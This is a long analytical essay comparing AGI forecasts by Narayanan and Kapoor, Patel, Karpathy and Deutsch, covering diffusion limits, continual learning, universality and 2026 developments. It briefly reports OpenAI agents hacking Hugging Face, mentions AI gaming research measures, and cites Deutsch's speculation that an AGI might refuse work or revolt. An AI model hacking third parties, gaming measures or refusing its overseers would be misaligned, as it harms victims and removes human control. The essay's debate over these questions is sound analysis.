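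Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

### The precedent of electricity

The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains from electrifying factories took nearly forty years to show up after Edison opened his first central power station. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

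This is good evidence that a powerful technology can spread slowly even when it plainly works, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Power companies had to build generators and run wires, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people are slow to change their routines even when a product is free and available to everyone at once. That is a fair answer for a tool, but AI, unlike an electric motor, might suggest improvements such as a better floor plan.

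### Why AGI wouldn't be a milestone

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*. OpenAI had recently released o3, and some commentators were calling it a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a much more competent system with the same design. It could find any web page it needed, and download and run any program. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. They thought this system would "arguably" be AGI, and that building it would take engineering and further training but no scientific breakthrough.

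That would count as scaling, so Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that scaling might produce something that deserves the name AGI, and they still expected its economic impact to take decades. But the system they imagined couldn't learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it, so it might not count as AGI under the definition used here. It would also be much less disruptive than an AI that could learn any job by doing it.

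They make the same point about speed in the original essay, where they call sudden improvements in AI methods "certainly possible" and write that their case holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up." Interest in the essay surged later in 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they called the surge strange because their view had never depended on how good the next model would be.

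By his 2026 keynote, Narayanan had come to agree that AGI is already here in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. But he doubts that AI is close to humanlike intelligence. A person can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it, while today's models can't improve their ideas like this while in use. Other scaling skeptics have similar doubts, but Narayanan's forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on them.

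### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves specified tasks, from power, which is its ability to change the world. Power depends on what people let the system do. An AI might design excellent medical experiments, for example, but it can't do a medical researcher's job unless someone lets it run them on patients. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," therefore describes the state of the world as much as the system, so no laboratory test could show that a company had built AGI.

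Narayanan adds that some tasks have limits that intelligence can't overcome. Nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow too fast. He and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that few real-world tasks would turn out like chess, where machines far outperform people. Mathematics is beginning to look like an exception, since OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems in October. But mathematicians don't need permission to prove theorems, so mathematics avoids most of the speed limits in the table.

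Cyberattacks also don't require the victim to give AI any power, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but worries about cyberattacks and biological threats. They recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting which models companies can release. But by their own argument, better defenses would also have to spread through thousands of organizations, which could be slow.

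### An AI that could do its own integration work

Nearly all of these speed limits depend on people having to fit AI into an organization. Byrnes expects AI that could learn any job unaided. It could read the firm's files, ask its colleagues about things nobody had written down, build whatever software it needed and notice that the approval process no longer made sense. Because this AI would need no integration work from anyone else, a firm could adjust to it as it does to a capable new employee, which doesn't take forty years.

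The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, complains that nobody has explained why AI couldn't do any given human task, including managing other AIs. A company that wants to automate a job can pay people to record themselves doing it, then train an AI on the recordings. Existing firms might resist automation, but new ones with mostly AI staff could take their customers.

Narayanan points to past predictions that underestimated how hard it is to replace workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more jobs for them. But software that reads scans does only part of a radiologist's job, so we can learn little from this case about an AI that could do all of it.

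Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. They expect oversight, law and business incentives to slow adoption even if agents were capable enough. They argue that firms won't give an AI important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones, and that careless firms suffer for it. Waymo, the most cautious of four driverless-car companies they compare, became the safest and most successful. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Regulators can add pressure where the market doesn't provide enough. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) call some attempts to automate all human labor "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds.

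The argument from incentives is strongest while AI makes frequent mistakes. Suppose a human check costs $5 and catches every mistake, and each mistake costs the firm $200. If the AI gets 10% of cases wrong, a check prevents $20 of losses on average, so it is worth paying for. At a 1% error rate, it prevents only $2, so the firm saves money by skipping it. The firm breaks even at 2.5%. But if a mistake costs $1 million, checking pays until errors fall below one in 200,000. Firms would therefore have good reason to keep people involved in aviation and surgery, but could drop them early from routine office work.

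Law can slow adoption however good the AI gets, because legislators can require a human signature. But they have to choose to do this, and keep the requirement in place as the benefits lost to delay grow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a case where competition arguably made products worse for society and regulators were slow to act. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large exception.

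Part of their reply is about what people *should* do. Narayanan thinks letting AI own and run companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI had good goals. He admits that a slow, careful transition is "not guaranteed" and will take hard political work. Their forecast therefore depends partly on politics, and it could be wrong whether or not scaling works.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

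Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Such slow adoption overall fits the normal-technology view well, but the figure doesn't distinguish firms that have rebuilt their business around AI from firms that barely use it.

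Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI early and the models are very good at programming. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Narayanan offers an explanation in his keynote. Writing code was perhaps a third of software engineers' work, which also includes deciding what to build and testing, delivering and maintaining the code. Suppose a release used to take 30 hours, 10 of them spent on code. If 180% more coding activity means coding is 2.8 times as fast, those 10 hours shrink to about 3.6, and the release takes 23.6 hours. The team can then produce about 27% more releases, close to what the researchers found. Even instant coding would raise output by only 50%. The match may be partly luck,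 since 180% was the largest increase and activity isn't the same as speed.

In the same calculation, if AI also halved the other 20 hours, a release would take 13.6 hours and the team could produce 2.2 times as many. So the bottleneck in software development is partly work that AI can't yet do well but a better model could. The downloads are stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, because even a perfect programmer can't give users more time to try new apps.

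Revenue is the best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask for measures of how intensively people use AI, and revenue is one, since heavy users pay more. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

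Revenue can grow quickly without AI spreading widely if a minority of customers use it very heavily. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Annual revenue of $100 billion is still less than a tenth of a percent of world output. But if revenue tripled every year, it would reach $24 trillion within five years, about a fifth of today's world output. For the effects of AI to take decades, growth has to slow long before then. It probably will, as growth usually does, but the figures so far don't show when.

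### Self-improvement as the exception

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. They write that it might speed up AI methods without limit and cause "some discontinuities in impact," even if widespread diffusion took longer. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

Their later statements differ on how much this would change. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework should hold even if AI improved itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. Narayanan was more cautious in his July 2026 keynote, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. But he added that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

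Kapoor and his colleagues have since tested how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. A Nature report that the Chinese site Huxiu reprinted in October describes the experiment. They gave a system running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two machine-learning papers, one on how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and the other on how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing to do the research and write its own paper. It ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications, but it settled on hypotheses too early and left much of its time and computing unused. The original papers' authors graded one of its papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

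In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) got a similar result at Epoch AI. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. OpenAI, by contrast, claims that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen, but tasks that short don't require most of the judgment that a long project needs.

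These tests are small, and Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models. One expert told Nature that tighter controls on the system would fix some of its problems, which is believable because better software raised ARC-AGI-3 scores. AI can also speed up researchers without replacing them, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a nonprofit that will repeat such tests regularly and study what delays adoption. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt.

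Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to expect hospitals, courts and schools to change slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company, where most of the limits on adoption barely apply. A company that builds a better AI system for doing AI research is also its first user. It already has the computers, its staff know how to use the system, and it needs no regulator's approval to try it on the next experiment.

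## Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy: one missing ability, two forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads slowly because organizations change slowly. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, calls explanations like this "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks firms would eagerly use AI if it could do the work, and that it mainly lacks continual learning, the ability to learn from experience while in use and retain what it learns. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, also said in October 2025 that AI lacks this ability.

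Patel expected the economy to take off once AI could learn on the job. Karpathy expected growth to stay at about 2% a year, as it did after computers arrived. Their disagreement has little to do with scaling. Patel has since changed his forecast, though he still doesn't think anyone has built AI that can learn on the job.

### What continual learning is

Suppose a podcaster hires a video editor. The first cuts are poor, and the podcaster explains why. Six months later, the editor knows what the audience likes and has fixed problems that nobody else noticed. A language model might do better than the editor on the first day, but after six months it would be no better than when it started.

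Patel (2025) described this problem in a June essay. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, which he still paid a person to do. The models improved within a session, making better suggestions after he rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft, but they had lost that understanding of his style by the next session.

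A language model holds information in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training and normally fixed afterward, and in its context window, the text currently available to it. Karpathy told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that the weights are like a hazy memory of something read a year ago, while the context window is like working memory.

Patel compared how much information a model stores per token (a word or piece of a word) from its training data and from its context. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy thinks that people move the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

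### Why longer contexts and notes are only partial substitutes

The obvious fix, letting the model see everything that has ever happened on the job, would take a great deal of computation in a standard transformer, which compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion makes the context 500 times as long and this part of the work 250,000 times as large. Patel considered that uneconomic without a new design, according to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). Sparse attention reduces the computation by skipping most of the comparisons, and Karpathy saw early signs of it in a DeepSeek model.

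Another fix is to summarize long sessions, as Claude Code does. But Patel found that it would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, which would never be good enough for a beginner to play Charlie Parker.

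Notes have worked better than this comparison suggests. The software developer Reece (2026), whose coding agent had built up 7 megabytes of notes, or about a million words, called the memory of language models "almost indistinguishable from learning." An essay on Interconnects argues that longer contexts and better retrieval will look just like continual learning. But Patel had already acknowledged that programming is a favorable case, because so much of the work is text. It is easier to write down which database a firm uses than what makes a joke funny.

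Developers could also keep training a model's weights on its experience at work. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Karpathy points to another danger when a model trains on its own reflections. The reflections have to be varied, but models tend to repeat themselves (he says ChatGPT knows about three jokes), so too much of this training makes the model worse.

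In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could work much like learning on the job. He thinks AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but that both are differences of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, ordinary scaling might produce continual learning, so its absence today would be a weak reason to doubt scaling.

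### Patel's forecast: many workers with one memory

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" when this happened, because copies of an AI could pool what they learned. In the December essay, he described one way this could work, suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge. Copies of a model do different jobs, a central model learns from all their experience, and the next copies start with everything it knows.

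Suppose an accountant sees a particular tax problem once in 50 years. Ten thousand AI accountants would see it about 200 times in one year, and afterwards every copy could handle it. Patel thought an AI that learned every job this way might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its algorithms.

Pooling what AIs learn would have limits. An AI would probably learn most of what there is to know about a tax problem from the first few cases, so pooling more of them would add little. Some knowledge is also specific to one workplace. Patel describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The judgment depends partly on how that laboratory prepares its slides, so lessons from one laboratory might not help in another. Many firms would also refuse to share what an AI had learned about their business.

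Greenblatt also argued that an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, using the same amount of computation, could become vastly superhuman almost at once. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. He took the possibility of such a jump as a sign that AI will first learn less efficiently than people, or use more computation for each lesson.

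### How the December essay changed the forecast

Patel's December essay still forecast an explosive ending, but described a gradual route to it in more detail. He wrote that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement." He compared it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this could be powerful, and developers were still improving it five years later. Patel expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected rivals to copy each advance, so the first company to make progress wouldn't pull far ahead.

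This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since in June he had already predicted a "broken early version" and plenty of warning. He expected a gradual route because companies release unfinished products and copy one another, which would be just as true if scaling worked.

A gradual solution could still have sudden effects. If AI does 80% of the work in an office and people have to do the rest, the same staff can handle at most five times as much. At 90% they can handle ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. At 100%, the number of staff no longer limits output. Steady progress in what AI can do would therefore bring slow gains for years, then very large ones. In 2025, Patel forecast gradual progress in capability but fairly sudden effects, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capability jumps.

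### Karpathy's forecast: a decade of work and no break in growth

Karpathy estimated that it would take a decade to build agents that a firm could use like an employee or an intern. He said that agents in 2025 weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle images and sound well enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't learn continually. He considered these problems difficult but tractable. He based the ten-year figure on intuition, after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

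Karpathy's forecast also came from his experience with driverless cars. He had a nearly perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, yet the work still wasn't finished in 2025. He calls the process a "march of nines" because each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla managed two or three nines in five years. At that rate, going from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to a product that works 99.999% of the time would take about 7 to 10 years.

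Karpathy doesn't expect one discovery to account for most future progress. When he rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, applying 33 years of better algorithms halved its errors, but further gains needed more data and computing. He expects all of these to keep improving together, which he calls "everything plus 20%", and guesses that AI in ten years will still be a giant neural network trained in roughly today's way. He is a mild scaling skeptic because he thinks language models need several new ideas but doesn't expect something entirely different to replace them.

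Karpathy makes a separate argument about growth. He looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the figures for total economic output and couldn't find it. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its effects spread out over so many years that they disappeared into the existing trend. He sees AI as more of the same. Compilers and search engines already helped engineers build better tools, so in his view recursive self-improvement has been going on for decades. He expects it to continue, with economic growth still at about 2%.

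The steady trend is evidence that even very important inventions needn't raise the growth rate. But like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, Karpathy's concerns only effects, so capability could still jump suddenly. His argument also doesn't depend on language models failing, because he would expect the same trend if scaling worked.

### The premise on which they differ

Patel replied that AGI would differ from a computer or a phone because "it's labor itself." Like skilled immigrants, billions of AI workers would find their own place in the economy, start companies and invent things. He pointed out that growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades. The two cities are a weaker comparison because they could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere.

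Karpathy answered that computers had been doing people's work for a long time without changing the growth trend. He said Patel was "presupposing some discrete jump" to a fully flexible human mind in a box. Patel denied this and said that the Industrial Revolution had no single decisive invention, yet growth still became ten times faster.

So they mainly disagree about whether AI will become a complete substitute for a worker or keep doing some tasks while people do the rest, not about whether there will be a magic moment. Karpathy predicted that AI would "fail at some other things" and spread gradually. As long as that's true, people are the bottleneck and 2% growth is believable. But Patel had asked what would happen after true AGI, which by definition could do those other things too. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* similarly objects that Karpathy is partly denying the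 premise of AGI.

Continual learning matters so much to Patel because he thinks it separates a worker from a tool. Karpathy saw it as one of many abilities that models lacked. His view on growth was tentative, though, and he told Patel he was willing to be convinced either way.

### What happened in 2026

One thing Karpathy wanted was a giant scratchpad that a model could edit as it worked, and Reece's folder of notes is roughly a simple version of that. Others want to change how networks learn. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Sutton as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable."

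In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argued that continual learning would end the separation between training and use. This would make a jump in ability harder to predict, because tests before release wouldn't show what a model learned in the following six months.

Human-level continual learning hasn't arrived. In late November, Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but still couldn't be his video editor.

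Even so, Patel had come to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027, defining it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He now expects AI to automate AI research first, and then to make as much progress in one year as there was in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

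This reverses part of the December essay, in which Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI. He changed his mind after AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics while showing little sign that it could ask deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and can measure whether they do. He also cites Anthropic's figure that by August Claude was leading over 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

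The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure that AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But GPT-6 Astra already learns the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people, and Patel himself says it can't learn to edit his videos. An AI researcher could therefore score very well on his measure without finding the ability he cares about.

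Patel still thinks the same ability is missing, but he now expects AI to help find it. When he earlier forecast a gradual solution, he assumed people would do the research at roughly their usual pace.

Karpathy has changed his mind about coding agents. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that he went from calling them "slop" in October 2025 to "alien tools" two months later. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that by March he hadn't written a line of code in months. This change removes one of his reasons for a long timeline, since he had told Patel that agents were bad at writing code unlike anything written before, which AI research requires. It doesn't affect his argument about growth, because he already counted engineers using AI to build better AI as business as usual.

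## David Deutsch: a sharp line between AGI and everything else

Karpathy sees AI as a long list of abilities that improve more or less together. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks one ability, creating new explanations, separates AGI from every other program. He defines AGI by this ability and would regard any program that had it as a person. In his view a program either has it or doesn't, so AGI would have to arrive in a single step.

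Unlike the doubts of the critics discussed so far, Deutsch's doubts about present methods therefore imply fairly directly that AGI would arrive suddenly. But he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion to follow, because he thinks an AGI could understand only what people can also understand. This argument is weaker than his case for a sudden arrival, since two minds that can understand the same things may still differ enormously in what they get done.

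### What universality means

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes "jumps to universality," in which a small change lets a system do everything of a certain kind instead of only some of it. One of his examples is the history of numerals. Ordinary Roman numerals stop at 3,999, because the largest symbol, M, means 1,000 and the usual rules allow only three in a row. A bar over a numeral multiplies it by 1,000. How far the system goes depends on how many bars the rules allow:

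| Bars allowed | Largest number |
|---|---|
| None | 3,999 |
| One | 3,999,999 |
| Two | 3,999,999,999 |
| Any number | No largest number |

Each extra bar extends the system a thousandfold but leaves a limit. Changing "two bars" to "any number of bars" removes the limit, and the new rule is no harder to learn than the old one. A system either has a largest number or it doesn't, so there is no halfway point. Even Archimedes' system, which named numbers as large as a 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros, had a limit.

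Computers made a similar jump. In Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch recalls that washing machines used to have circuit boards that could only run washing machines. They now contain universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory, because general-purpose chips became cheaper than specialized circuits.

Deutsch thinks minds have their own kind of universality. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his claim that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers," meaning beings that can in principle explain anything that can be explained. This requires much more than universal computation, since the chip in a washing machine is also a universal computer but does not explain anything. Deutsch would say it lacks the right program, which nobody yet knows how to write.

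### Why better AI might bring AGI no nearer

*Knowledge Creation and AI*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk by David Deutsch, says that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI." Deutsch uses chess programs as an example of progress in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the program's search to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that developers will have to stop setting a testable goal and training a program to meet it, because nobody can specify a new idea in advance.

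If Deutsch is right, scaling language models can't produce AGI, and the usual warning signs are useless for predicting it. Time horizons and ARC-AGI scores could rise for decades without AGI getting any closer, and AGI could also appear in a year when they had barely changed.

The remaining gap might still be small. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for Aeon magazine, Deutsch argued that people have this ability and apes don't, so the information for it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, or about 9 megabytes at two bits each, and most of those differences probably have nothing to do with thinking. Deutsch found it plausible that AGI is a single idea away, though that idea would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

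But this comparison starts from an ape's brain, which nobody knows how to build either. If building an artificial ape takes ten inventions and building an artificial person takes one more, the DNA argument applies only to the last one. Most of the parts LeCun says are missing would be among the first ten.

Deutsch also thinks nobody can say when the idea will come. He takes this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Future knowledge depends on ideas people haven't had yet, and anyone who could predict those ideas would already have them. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses Popper's argument against AI 2027. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls forecasts that ignore this "prophecy," as opposed to prediction from present knowledge.

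Popper's argument shows that we can't know the content of a discovery in advance, but we may still be able to estimate when one will come. A historian could count how often mathematicians settle famous problems and make a reasonable guess about the next twenty years without knowing any of the proofs. The argument also counts against confident long timelines. Deutsch told Pinker he guessed that AGI was a very long way off because he saw no sign of it, but if AGI needs one unforeseen idea, there may be no sign of it until someone has that idea.

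### Could training find creativity by accident?

*AI doom highlights* collects replies to an essay that, like Deutsch, argued that AGI needs a very different kind of algorithm. One commenter answered that strong enough reinforcement learning would select for creativity and agency anyway. If creativity improved scores, training would select for it even if nobody understood it.

Deutsch's own history of universality makes this easier to believe. The people who improved numerals and early computers mostly had narrower aims, such as keeping accounts or calculating tables, and got universality as a by-product. He thinks human creativity began in much the same way. In the 2019 essay, he argues that our ancestors' brains evolved to copy complicated behavior, not to innovate, because hardly anyone innovated. To copy someone cutting a groove in a piece of wood, a child has to guess what the groove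 is for, and a mind that can make such guesses can also have new ideas.

Pretraining is imitation too, so if the pressure to imitate well gave our ancestors creativity, it might do the same for a language model. Deutsch would answer that there is more than one kind of imitation. When Pinker said that children work out why people are making noises, whereas language models extract statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, Deutsch agreed and added that the children are "forming explanations." Children and language models do start differently, but that doesn't rule out a network starting to form explanations under enough pressure to predict. If one did, AGI could arrive abruptly along the path that Deutsch considers a dead end.

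### A new person with ordinary reach

Deutsch doesn't expect superintelligence, and his reason comes from the theory of computation. Any universal computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory, and the brain is a universal computer. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he says that visiting aliens could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, "but that's it." He applies this to AGI too, and adds that people could use the same technology to increase their own speed and memory. So he rejects the worry that an AGI might be to us as we are to insects.

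His view therefore includes a *step in kind* but no sudden *rise in power*. A system takes a step in kind when it becomes able to do something no earlier system could do at all, and it rises in power when it achieves more. For example, a numeral system can become universal, able to represent any number, even while nobody needs to count past fifty. Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child, and the first AGI might resemble a newborn, which understands almost nothing yet but could eventually understand anything.

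Deutsch gives several other reasons to doubt an explosion. Developing better hardware requires experiments, which take time however fast the AGI thinks. An AGI would also have a reason not to copy itself, because it would have to share its computers and other possessions with the copy. And a creative mind can't be reliably obedient, so it might refuse to work on AI. Deutsch considers it slavery to force an AGI to work, and thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe.

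These reasons don't rule out AGI becoming much more powerful. An AGI that thought like a good researcher but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Ten thousand copies would do ten million years of thinking in a year. None of them would have an idea beyond human understanding, but people could read only a tiny fraction of what they wrote.

Deutsch expects people to speed up as well. In his January 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, but they moved on without settling the question. A company can move a program to faster chips in an afternoon, whereas upgrading a brain would probably take surgery and years of trials. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. A person who can hold only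 so much in mind may carry out every step of a calculation without understanding the result.

The need for experiments is a better reason to expect slow progress, but it applies mainly to hardware. Researchers can test a new training method on computers they already have. The cost of copying matters less if a company owns the data center and makes the copies itself. Deutsch would consider it a crime for the company to force the copies to work, but then preventing the explosion would depend on law and conscience rather than physical limits.

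He also told Patel that an ape's brain probably has enough memory to run a human mind, if someone could rewire its neurons. If so little hardware is enough, existing data centers might be able to run many AGIs as soon as someone had the program, which is another overhang. Steven Byrnes, who also thinks a fairly simple idea is missing, expects superintelligence to follow quickly.

Human evolution gives Deutsch one precedent for a change in kind without a rise in power. It is the only known case in which thought began, and hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed. But he blames the stasis on cultures that punished every new idea, and writes that progress would otherwise have been rapid, "just as we hope will happen when we create artificial ones." An AGI built now would join a society that rewards discovery, so by his explanation the long delay shouldn't happen again.

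### Cats, children and degrees of creativity

Animals that seem slightly creative are a problem for the view that creativity is all or nothing. Patel asked about a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. It seems to have guessed how the door works and tested the guess. Deutsch replied that genes can hold very sophisticated programs for dealing with unfamiliar places. For example, a wolf chasing a rabbit has to dodge trees in an arrangement it has never seen. But a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, he said, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. In the 2012 essay, he also says that apes' ability to recognize themselves in a mirror shows no hint of general intelligence.

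This reply could be right but is hard to test, because an unknown genetic program could explain almost anything an animal does. Deutsch adds that the same program would make another wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. But he accepts that an AGI could be a fully deterministic program, in which case two copies would also behave identically in the same circumstances.

In one survey, 21% to 24% of Americans scored at a level where they couldn't find the expiry date on a driver's license. Patel asked Deutsch whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is what people have learned and what they want to learn. He compares them to a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it. When Patel pointed out that identical twins raised apart have similar IQs, Deutsch suggested that parents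 might respond to some trait that researchers haven't identified. This answer is weak because it relies on an unknown cause when a known one would explain the similarity.

Even if Deutsch is right about everyone's potential, very few people could have done what he did in physics. People with the same reach differ hugely in what they achieve, so we could infer little about an AGI's power from knowing that it had the same reach.

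Children pose another difficulty for Deutsch's sharp line. When Walker asked whether they form explanations from birth, Deutsch said, "Don't ask me." If the ability is all or nothing, it must switch on at some moment, but no parent has ever noticed it happen. Deutsch shares Turing's hope that we'll know an AGI when we see one, but developers might miss the moment too, because a newly creative program that knew very little could look worse than an ordinary chatbot.

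### The mathematics of 2026

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes what would change Deutsch's mind. Sam Altman proposed that a future GPT-8 might solve quantum gravity, then explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

Part of the test now seems less remote. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for quantum gravity. The framework is still only a candidate, however. VentureBeat also notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, and Deutsch considers choosing the problem to be most of thinking.

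Deutsch has held to this standard for decades. He traces it to a lecture, probably in the 1980s, about robots that evolved surprising ways of walking. He realized that the robots would never do anything else unless a graduate student thought of it. His standard can sound like an excuse for dismissing recent achievements, but it predates them, so a common criticism of skeptics doesn't fit him. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who dismiss each achievement of AI and promise to reconsider after the next one. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who, less than a week after the Riemann proof, said AI wasn't creative because it had never come up with a question as good as Riemann's.

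Deutsch's own examples still make the 2026 results hard to dismiss. He told Naval that Henry Cavendish used "tremendous creativity" to measure the constant in Newton's law of gravity. The question came from Newton's theory, and Cavendish's creativity went into working out how to answer it. By that standard, Claude's crucial suggestion in the Riemann proof could be creative even though Riemann posed the problem and Alpöge chose it.

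Deutsch might repeat what he told Pinker about ChatGPT, that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. But a calculator follows a known method, and no known method led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He could also argue that a proof needn't explain anything. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, "not theorems, by themselves."

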